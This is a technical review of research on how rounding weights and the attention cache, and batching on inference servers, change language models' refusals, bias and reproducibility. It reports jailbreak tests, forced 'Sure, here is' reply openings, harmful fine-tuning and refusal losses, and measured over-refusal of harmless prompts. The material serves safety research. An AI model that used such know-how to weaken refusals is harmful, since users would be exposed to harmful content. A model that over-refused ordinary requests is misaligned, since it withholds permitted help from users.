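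For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists labeled answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 7.4% of them at full precision and 7.8% after 4-bit rounding with QUIK, a method that leaves some important weights unrounded. With a different method at 2 bits, unsafe answers rose to 13.5%, and another 6.3% were gibberish or repetition. The researchers then compared more methods on two models using an AI judge that agreed with the linguists 92% of the time. At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama, with 93.3% safe answers compared with 93.1% before rounding. It was the least safe for Mistral 7B, where safe answers fell from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ, another method, reduced the share of safe answers by 3.6 percentage points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral.

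### The same amount of rounding with different effects

Kaya offers the best explanation for these conflicting results. Working alone, Kaya studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data. In one test, the model was given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and continued from there. In the other, it wrote the whole reply itself to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around refusals.

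In the default 4-bit format, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

Kaya then tested whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. Each weight's rounding error is its rounded value minus its original value. Kaya made several versions of these errors by shuffling them within each group of weights, replacing them with random noise of the same size, reversing their signs, halving them, or doubling them, and then added each version to the original weights.

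| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Default 4-bit error with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

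Random errors of the same size as the rounding errors had no consistent effect. Reversing the signs of the rounding errors seemed to reverse their effect, although neither reversed result was significant on its own. The change in behavior also grew roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. The direction of the change therefore came mainly from the particular set of rounding errors. Every format, group size and calibration set produces different errors, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ from the original in opposite directions.

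This conclusion is less certain for Llama than for Qwen. The three shuffled versions of Llama lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, about half the real effect, while the three with random noise raised it by 2.5 points. Part of Llama's shift may therefore be a more general response to errors of that size.

A standard quality check wouldn't have caught the problem. With only half the rounding error, Llama's predictions of ordinary text barely changed, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often. Kadadekar's audit similarly found that, for each of 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

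Differences in conversion and prompts may help explain why several published results disagree. Kadadekar and Kaya both made AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Refusal rates fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's versions, while Kaya's AWQ version hardly changed and the GPTQ version became more cautious. They converted the model differently, and conversion can go badly wrong, as Kaya's failed GPTQ conversion of Qwen2.5-3B shows. Kadadekar also tested plain harmful requests, while Kaya tested jailbreaks. Prompts can matter a lot. When Kaya forced replies to the same 400 jailbreaks to begin with "Sure, here is", Llama's shift toward caution disappeared.

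The measured increase in harmful replies also depends on who judges them. In Kaya's first test, the increase for Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points according to the AI judge and 19.4 according to Kaya's own blind labels, which had a margin of error from 6.0 to 33.4. The program cut off most replies after 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, whereas the AI judge tended to do so only if the harmful content itself appeared.

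Studies that count label flips will also find more damage than studies that compare overall rates. In the first test, Kaya's 8-bit models gave different verdicts from the originals on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but the flips went both ways and the overall rates didn't change significantly.

The two audits do agree that Q4_K_M had little effect on refusals. This finding covers only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Kaya found nothing that predicts which versions will change behavior.

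### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara, at the University of Southern California, tested larger models than the other audits did and measured bias as well as refusals. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, rounded to about 5.2, 2.8 and 1.1 bits per weight. The refusal rate for harmful requests hardly changed, from 97.9% in BF16 to 97.7% at 1.1 bits. On BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 97.2% to 96.8%. Ferrara also asked 320 open-ended questions in eight languages and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each answer endorsed a stereotype. It judged that 23.8% of answers did at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 and 26.6% at 1.1.

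Ferrara concludes that a quantized model reaches users "measurably more biased", but did not give the open-ended test to the full-precision (BF16) model, which may produce just as many stereotypes. The results show that a model can pass refusal and multiple-choice tests and still give biased answers, but not that rounding to 4 bits made it more biased.

The one-in-four rate also depends on a broad definition of a stereotype. In one example, a user asked in Spanish for a speech praising the dedication of colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador. The 1.1-bit model praised their dedication, creativity and team spirit, and the judges counted this as a stereotype. A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, found far fewer stereotypes but a steeper rise, from 4.2% at 5.2 bits to 7.8% at 1.1 bits. By its count, letting the models reason first roughly halved the rate in Qwen3.6-27B but made little difference in Gemma-4-31B.

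There is better evidence that rounding well below 4 bits increases bias. On a second open-ended benchmark, with about 960 answers at each precision, Claude Sonnet 5 found biased text in 13.5% of answers at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. Ferrara also cites a test in which rounding to 3 bits made 6% to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers stereotypical. Averages can hide such changes. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of models such as Llama 3.1 8B. According to Ferrara's summary, flips in opposite directions often canceled out, even though results for particular groups changed greatly.

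To explain why refusals might hold up better than open-ended answers, Ferrara uses a simple model of how rounding flips a decision:

probability of a flip = Φ(−m/σ)

The chance that rounding flips a model's choice from the unbiased or safe continuation to a biased or unsafe one is Φ(−m/σ), where m is the margin by which the model prefers the unbiased or safe continuation, σ is the typical shift that rounding causes in that margin, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit doubles σ. If the margin is three times σ, removing one bit raises the chance of a flip from 0.13% to 6.7%. Safety training gives refusals wide margins because it rewards them directly, but it seldom rewards a model for leaving stereotypes out of a travel tip, so the margin there is probably narrower.

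The formula treats the shift as random with an average of zero. Kaya's results suggest this is wrong for an individual copy of a model, because the same rounding errors apply to every prompt and can push many margins in the same direction. Clear refusals would still hold because their margins are wide, but borderline refusals could shift together.

### Rounding that removes harm

If rounding tends to weaken small recent updates, it should also weaken harmful ones. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, tested this with BitDelta, a method for hosting many fine-tuned versions of one model. BitDelta keeps the original weights at full precision and reduces the change from fine-tuning to one bit per weight:

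served weights = original weights + γ · sign(fine-tuned weights − original weights)

The scale γ starts at the average size of the change, and the program then adjusts it on calibration data. Each additional fine-tuned version needs about a tenth of the usual storage.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on either 100 harmful examples or 10 examples that taught it to obey every instruction. Compressing the resulting weight changes with BitDelta reduced the harm from fine-tuning by up to 66% and reduced usefulness by less than 10%. BitDelta doesn't alter the original weights, which make the model refuse harmful requests, and a less precise version of the fine-tuning is less able to override those refusals. This benefit depends on the original model being safe. If a company fine-tuned an unsafe base model to refuse harmful requests and then compressed the change, the compression could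 weaken the refusals.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to round the weights to 8 bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions had a significantly different refusal rate after correction for multiple tests. The 8-bit GGUF models in Kadadekar's audit stayed within 2.6 points of the original, and unlearned knowledge stayed hidden at 8 bits in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But a 7-billion-parameter model then needs about 7.4 GB instead of 4 GB.

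Protecting critical weights means keeping them at higher precision, and the results depend on how a method chooses them. QUIK protects weights that matter for general accuracy, which worked for Llama and failed for Mistral. In Kaya's study, a mixed format that stores some weights in 6 bits left Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 8.0 points, no better than plain 4-bit rounding. Choosing weights for their role in safety makes more sense in principle. Kadadekar found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, although this didn't predict which models lost their refusals. The strongest evidence is still that Chen and colleagues repaired a 4-bit Llama model by updating only its safety-critical weights.

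Another approach changes what the quantizer is optimized to preserve. GPTQ and AWQ minimize errors on general text, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds an alignment objective. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the rounding step to restore refusals that a model lost during fine-tuning, which takes 40 minutes on one consumer GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. Le proposes moving the rounded weights back toward directions associated with safe behavior. These methods need little compute, but a fair test has to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

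Quantization-aware training simulates rounding during training. The forward pass uses weights rounded to the deployment format, so the loss reflects the rounding errors. The backward pass skips the rounding step, and the optimizer updates a high-precision copy of the weights. Training can then find weights that work well after rounding.

Rounding the weights during training doesn't by itself protect refusals, because the model adapts only to what the training data contains. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training all of Llama's weights on harmless conversations while rounding them to 4 bits made the model less safe. The training data would also need to include refusals and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kaya's and Kadadekar's results don't apply to models rounded during training, since both studied rounding after training.

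The most thorough tests of training that prepares a model for rounding come from research on unlearning. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the text to be forgotten. For the Harry Potter model in the table above, this cut the score after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4, but the model's score on related knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2%.

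Newer methods seem to involve less of a trade-off. *QUAIL* trains the model to have a margin in its outputs wide enough for forgetting to survive rounding, and reports competitive performance on the knowledge the model keeps. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) sets a minimum size for each weight change. If the rounding step is 0.01, any change of at least 0.01 always alters the stored value. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a word-for-word memory score of 0.87 for the novels at 4 bits, compared with 94.0 for the original model, also at 4 bits. On news articles, however, the score for remembered facts still rose by 9.4 points after rounding.

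*KUDA* (2026) reports the most safety-relevant of these tests. It removed hazardous knowledge, as measured by the WMDP benchmark, and found that rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits did not consistently restore it, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Teams could use similar methods to make refusals survive rounding, but forgetting a fixed body of text is a narrower goal than refusing harmful requests of every kind.

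## Rounding the attention cache

Engineers round a model's weights once, before deployment. They can also round the KV cache, which a server fills anew in every conversation. Rounding the cache doesn't change the weights, but it gives the model a slightly wrong record of the text so far, including the user's request.

### What the cache holds

In each attention layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the model mixes into the result. The cache keeps every key and value, so it grows by the same amount with each token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

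Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 3,072 numbers in each key and each value. In a 16-bit format it needs:

bytes per token = 2 (key and value) · 32 layers · 3,072 numbers · 2 bytes = 393,216

A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore needs a 0.4 GB cache and one of 128,000 tokens needs 50 GB, while the model's weights take 7.6 GB. Many other models share keys and values between parts of a layer, which makes their caches several times smaller, but a server has to hold many conversations at once. Rounding to 8 bits halves the cache. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues report in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that this raised the output of a busy server running Llama-3.1-8B by 14.9%.

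### One large value and a coarse grid

As with weights, integer rounding uses an evenly spaced grid, which here runs from the smallest value to the largest:

step = (largest value − smallest value) / (2^b − 1)

Each position in a key or value is called a channel, and a few channels, called outliers, have much larger values than the rest. Suppose one channel ranges from 0 to 15 over a conversation and another from 0 to 0.45. Rounding to b = 4 bits divides a range into 15 equal steps. If both channels share a scale, the step is 1, and values of 0.2 and 0.4 in the small channel both round to 0. If the small channel has its own scale, its step is 0.03, and the same values round to 0.21 and 0.39.

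Per-tensor rounding uses one scale for all the keys in a layer and another for all the values. Per-token rounding gives each token its own scale, but an outlier channel still makes the rounding coarse for every other channel of that token. Per-channel rounding avoids this but requires storing more scales. A common compromise is to use one scale for every 64 neighboring channels, so an outlier affects only the other 63 channels in its group.

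FP8 behaves differently because it is a floating-point format, in which each number has its own exponent. The E4M3 version, which has 3 mantissa bits, stores 0.2 as 0.203 even when 0.2 shares a scale with 15. The E5M2 version has 2 mantissa bits and stores 0.2 as 0.1875.

### Refusals lost and refusals gained

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. These included 840 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets, 450 prompts from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious, and 541 instruction-following tasks as a capability control. The researchers rounded the cache to between 8 and 2 bits, with one scale per token, and generated replies with greedy decoding. They used the WildGuard classifier to label refusals, and its labels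 matched human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

The researchers mainly report the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance. They compare it with perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | Bits | Perplexity | Refusal rate on AdvBench | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
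| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 6.86 → 62.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 6.43 → 31.0 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4 | 3.71 → 4.09 | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.2% |

Xu and colleagues' main example is Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by a factor of only 1.03. But its overall refusal rate fell by just 1.2 points, because it stopped refusing 50 requests and began refusing 44 others. Before rounding, the model complied with more than a third of the harmful requests. Rounding mostly changed which requests it refused, much as Kaya's 8-bit weights produced flips in both directions. Perplexity did not reveal these flips, but the overall loss of safety was small.

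Yi-1.5-9B is better evidence that perplexity can fail to reveal a loss of safety. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by 26%, an increase an operator might notice without suspecting that refusals had fallen. Perplexity was misleading in the opposite direction for Llama-3.1-8B. It rose almost fivefold, yet the model refused more harmful requests than before, partly because it had become indiscriminate and also refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 7.6%. Kadadekar found quality scores just as unreliable a guide to safety when the weights are rounded.

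The collapse of Qwen-2.5-7B is the largest in the table, but it affected more than refusals and was easy to notice. The model's perplexity was 44,985, which means it could hardly predict text at all. It also refused 97.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and passed only 16.6% of the instruction-following tasks, down from 69.5%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that no bit-width is safe for every model. Their results support this below 8 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B broke down at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B still refused 98.3% of AdvBench requests at 3 bits. With 8-bit integers, however, no model's refusal rate on AdvBench changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

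Eight-bit floating point (FP8) did worse when Xu and colleagues tested it in real serving software, running Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench prompts. The model refused 99 prompts with an unrounded cache, 93 with the E4M3 format of FP8 and 69 with the E5M2 format. This is the audit's most practically relevant result, although it rests on one model and few prompts. Xu and colleagues blame the small number of mantissa bits. An error of a few percent in a very large key could also shift the attention scores considerably. Outliers that flatten their neighbors can't be the main cause, because FP8 preserves small values.

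The main tests omitted the system prompt, the hidden instructions that operators usually place before a conversation. Adding one that told the model to refuse harmful requests cut Mistral-7B's lost refusals at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B's lost refusals fell much less, from 90.3% to 79.9%.

The way researchers count refusals can also make a model appear to refuse less often than it does. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, shrank the cache by discarding 70% of its entries instead of rounding them. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of filler. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% by a keyword count but went from 99.0% to 99.5% by a trained classifier, because the model was still declining, but without the stock phrases. In 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed, a human sided with the classifier.

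### Why perplexity can miss the damage

Perplexity averages over every token of ordinary text, whereas a refusal can depend on a few tokens and a small part of the model's activations. Xu and colleagues express this as a ratio of signal to rounding noise:

signal-to-noise for refusal = α · signal-to-noise for the whole activation

Here α is the ratio of the signal's average strength in the directions that control refusal to its average strength overall. If α is 0.01, noise that is negligible relative to the whole activation is 100 times larger relative to the refusal signal. The paper describes refusal as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, but this range is based on assumed values of α that would fit the results, not on measurements of α.

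### A diagnosis from 20 prompts

The same three researchers, two at Stanford and one at Caltech, present the diagnosis separately in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*. The paper covers eleven models of the same sizes and repeats the Mistral result, so it does not independently confirm the audit.

The diagnosis builds on earlier work on how models represent refusal. One group had found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, meaning one weighted combination of channels, and another had found that it depends on several. Xu and colleagues argue that these are two ends of a spectrum. Refusal is concentrated in Qwen-2.5-7B, where rounding only the first of 28 layers to 3 bits removed 68.8% of refusals. It is more distributed in Yi-1.5-9B, where rounding any one of 33 of the 48 layers removed more than 10%. When rounding turned a refusal into compliance, Qwen's reply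 always changed from the first token, while Mistral-7B's typically changed around the sixth.

The researchers attribute a model's place on this spectrum to its post-training rather than its architecture. But the audited models also differ in their pre-training, so comparing them can't establish that post-training is the cause.

To diagnose a model, a team first rounds one layer at a time and uses at least 50 prompts to find the layer where rounding does the most damage. It then rounds that layer in two ways and compares the results on 20 prompts:

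per-channel reduction (PCR) = 1 − (refusals lost with per-channel scales) / (refusals lost with one scale)

In Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, rounding with one shared scale removed 34.2% of refusals, while rounding with per-channel scales removed 7.9%. Per-channel scales therefore avoided 77% of the loss, a score called the PCR. The PCR and the number of sensitive layers together indicate which of three failure modes applies.

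| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Typical sign | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier-crushes-safety | Refusal depends on small channels, which a shared grid flattens | PCR above 70%, few sensitive layers | One scale per 64 channels |
| Outlier-as-safety | Refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so finer scales hardly help | PCR below 30% | Keep the sensitive layers in 16 bits |
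| Multi-layer dilution | Small losses add up across many layers | Many sensitive layers | Combine both repairs |

A formula for the rounding error shows why the score separates the first two modes:

predicted PCR = 1 − (average squared range of the refusal channels) / (largest range)²

If the largest channel has a range of 15 and the refusal channels have a range of 0.45, the predicted score is 99.9%. If the refusal channels instead have a range of 14, the predicted score is 13%.

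The lowest score among the eleven models was 50%, so the audit contains no clear case of outlier-as-safety, which would require a score below 30%. The scores are also rough estimates because they come from only twenty prompts. Yi-1.5-9B's score rose from 50% to 90% on 200 new prompts, which moved it from the paper's "moderate" range to its "high" range.

### What the repairs recover and cost

The repairs need no retraining, and the diagnosis takes about 35 minutes on one GPU. In Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, using one scale per 64 channels cut the share of lost refusals from 91.8% to 2.7%, a recovery of 97%. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two layers in 16 bits cut the share from 90.3% to 1.9%. Recovery was lower elsewhere, down to 52% in Mistral-7B.

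The paper understates how much memory it takes to keep layers in 16 bits. It puts the extra memory for Qwen at 7%, but that is the share of layers left unrounded. Those two layers each take four times as much space as a rounded layer, so the cache grows by 21%. For Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits, the repair leaves 15 of 32 layers unrounded, which brings the average to 9.1 bits per number. Rounding the whole cache to 8 bits would take less space, and in the audit that model lost only 0.6% of its refusals at 8 bits, compared with 6.9% after the repair.

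A better quantizer can also prevent much of the damage without a diagnosis. KIVI gives each key channel its own scale and quantizes the values in small groups. At 4 bits, it cut the share of refusals that Qwen-2.5-7B lost from 90.3% to 13.8%. Protecting the keys makes sense because rounding them alone caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of the nine models tested this way. But DeepSeek-7B still lost 66.4% of its refusals with KIVI at 2 bits, although its PCR of 87.5% suggested that finer scales would work well.

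### How servers round the cache in practice

Operators have to turn cache rounding on in the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* describes an "auto" setting that keeps the model's own number format, and AWS documentation confirms that "auto" is the default. SGLang's *Quantized KV Cache* gives BF16 as the default. This documentation contradicts the ICML version of the audit, in which Xu and colleagues call cache rounding a "production default" in vLLM, SGLang and a third serving program.

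The audit's quantizers also differ from those vLLM and SGLang offer. Its main results come from a simulation that rounds keys and values to integers with one scale per token and immediately converts them back. The diagnosis uses one scale per layer, which the researchers chose because it is harsher. vLLM's documented option is FP8, with one scale per tensor or per attention head. SGLang offers FP8 with one scale per tensor and treats 4-bit caches as experimental. Both programs use a scale of 1.0 unless the operator supplies or calculates a better one. SGLang also recommends E4M3 over E5M2, the format that produced the audit's worst vLLM result.

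Tests suggest that newer models keep most of their ability with FP8 caches. When Kübler and colleagues used E4M3 with all scales at 1.0, Qwen3.5-27B lost at most 0.7 points on reasoning tests. They also found a fault on H100 GPUs that cut accuracy at finding facts in 128,000-token texts from 91% to 13%, and a software fix brought it back to 89%. Accuracy can therefore differ greatly between two versions of a program that use the same cache format.

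Easy tests can miss damage to a model's abilities as well as to its refusals. In SGLang's figures for GPT-OSS-120B, a 4-bit cache left accuracy at 92% on grade-school math but cut it from 75% to 35% on a math competition.

### Closed models

The audit covers only open models released by early 2025. Its method requires access to the server, because the researchers have to change the cache format and compare the answers with those from an unrounded cache. Outsiders usually don't know whether the provider of a closed model rounds the cache, which format it uses or whether it has already checked refusals. If a closed model complies with a harmful request, they can't tell whether it would have refused with an unrounded cache. The audit therefore doesn't estimate how many refusals closed models lose to rounding, if any. Providers could measure this themselves, and if they disclosed the cache format,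 outsiders would at least know which of the audit's results might apply.

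## Batching requests and the repeatability of safety tests

A model can refuse a request at one moment and answer the same request at the next, even when the server uses greedy decoding and doesn't round the weights or the cache. This can happen because servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

### Why the size of the group matters

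To generate one token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory. With a single user, it spends most of its time waiting for that data. With 32 users, it reads the weights once and uses them 32 times. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, express this as a ratio for a batch of M requests:

operations per byte read = (2 · M · number of weights) / (2 bytes · number of weights) = M

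Modern servers add and remove requests after every token, so the batch size can change many times during one answer.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the batch size affects how the software divides sums between GPU cores. A large batch has enough sums for every core to compute complete ones. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial totals. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which in BF16 can change the total.

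Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. This is evidence against many engineers' explanation that answers to the same prompt vary because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers, but each user controls only one of those requests and can't see how busy the server is.

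*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways the batch affects the result. Serving programs keep several versions of each operation and choose one based on the number of tokens in the batch. A server that has stored the earlier turns of a conversation also groups the attention sums differently from one that processes the whole text from scratch.

### One token, then the rest of the answer

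To see how often this changes the text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, but the texts can drift further apart from there.

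A numerical shift changes the chosen token only if it is larger than the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Cooper and colleagues measured that gap at 2.6 million positions in answers from three models. At a typical position, the top token was at least 50 times as probable as the second, a gap far too large for rounding to reverse. At about 1% of positions, however, the two log-probabilities were within 0.1 of each other. Switching to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06 in BF16, enough to change the top token at many of those positions.

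Long answers contain more close calls. If each token has a probability p of changing, then for an answer of L tokens:

probability of at least one change = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p, the chance of a change at each token, is 0.1%, a 100-token answer has a 10% chance of changing and a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. Over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a change is practically certain. Cooper and colleagues estimated p from the measured gaps and shifts, and the formula's predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they observed.

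Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how batching changes token probabilities. They ran multiple-choice questions through four models in batches of 2 to 16, on three types of NVIDIA GPU and one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably with the batch, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variation was similar in all the models, so one model's text changes more than another's mainly because the model is less certain or writes longer answers. Therefore, only borderline refusals are at risk of changing, and many token changes, such as "can't" in place of "cannot", don't affect the verdict.

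### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the computation batch-invariant, which means that a request's output has the same bits whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the program divides the work the same way at every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20%. For attention, the usual program cuts a sum into a number of pieces that can change with the batch. It might cut a conversation of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, for example. The batch-invariant program fixes the size of the pieces, so it always cuts 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

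With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 55 seconds instead of 26. A better attention program reduced this to 42 seconds.

The widely used serving programs SGLang and vLLM now offer such a mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. Both leave operators to decide whether to accept the slowdown, which varies widely across measurements. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a group of eleven needed repeatable output, the whole group had to use the slower code and throughput fell by 56%. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the two built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, although some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

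Newer methods add much less overhead. *LLM-42* generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed order and rolls back any that differ, so only the requests that must be repeatable need this extra work. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant instead of changing the arithmetic, and slowed vLLM by 5.4% to 6.9% in batches of four. Xin and colleagues kept the fast code but held constant the few settings that the serving program normally picks according to the batch. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard serving, with Llama-3.1-70B and a 30-billion-parameter model on four GPUs.

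The guarantee covers only one setup, so using a different number of GPUs, for example, can change the output again. Some forms of FP8 are also a problem because they use one scale factor for the activations of the whole batch. An unusually large value in one user's request can then change how the server rounds the values in other users' requests. Xin and colleagues note that such a server can't be batch-invariant unless it sets the scales differently.

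Batch-invariant code also helps reinforcement learning, where the training and generating programs need to compute matching probabilities. Xin and colleagues repeated the BF16 experiment in which Qi and colleagues had seen training collapse. With standard serving, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between updates 299 and 500. When both programs used the same batch-invariant code, their probabilities matched exactly and the reward reached 0.843. A lab could therefore justify the extra computing time in training even if it didn't want to spend it on serving customers.

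### Reasoning models on twelve systems

Laboratories differ in hardware as well as batch size. Yuan and colleagues varied both in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve systems, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each result across the twelve systems.

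| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024, BF16 | Accuracy on MATH500, BF16 | Accuracy on MATH500, FP32 | Answer length on AIME 2024, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 0.12 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 0.23 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
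| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 0.13 points | 119 tokens |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's summary is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst systems was larger. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem would vary by about as much. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by only about one point.

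The change in length is harder to dismiss, because the reasoning models' answers to the same AIME problem typically differed by thousands of tokens from one system to another. In BF16, the answers of the first model in the table diverged after 46 tokens on average, so nearly all of the reasoning was different text. Yuan and colleagues tested no harmful requests, but anyone who checks a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent would read a different text on each system.

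The probabilities varied slightly more in batches of 8 than in batches of 32, so smaller batches aren't always more stable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another small example. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to a prompt run alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, but in a batch of 8 the answer changed from token 58 onward. One prompt isn't enough to show how often this happens, but testers can't assume that a result for one batch size holds for larger or smaller ones.

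Averaging over repeated answers reduces the problem. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 on six of the systems. In BF16, the first model's average accuracy varied between systems by 1.7 points with 16 answers per AIME problem and by 0.4 points with 64.

They recommend computing in FP32 for a single greedy run, but this doubles both memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and its output text differed between systems on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

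With LayerCast, changes in the text are rare but still possible, because the order of the sums still depends on the GPU. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU and found that 31% to 100% of problems got different text in BF16, depending on the model and test, compared with at most 0.51% with LayerCast. They also found that the gap between the two most likely tokens can be arbitrarily small, so making the arithmetic ten times more precise reduces the number of changes tenfold but never eliminates them. Their own method fixes the order of the sums in the matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, and only one problem across all twelve combinations of model and test still got different text.

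### Refusals in different batches

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from a workshop paper by Kadadekar (2026), *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. It combines four studies, and the later ones considerably weaken the conclusion that the first suggested.

The first study used greedy decoding and gave three models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for bias. Questions about knowledge, reasoning and common misconceptions served as capability controls. The labels assigned by automatic scoring flipped in 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the capability tests. On a smaller set with a higher share of unstable prompts, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Safety behavior therefore looked three to four times as fragile as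 capability.

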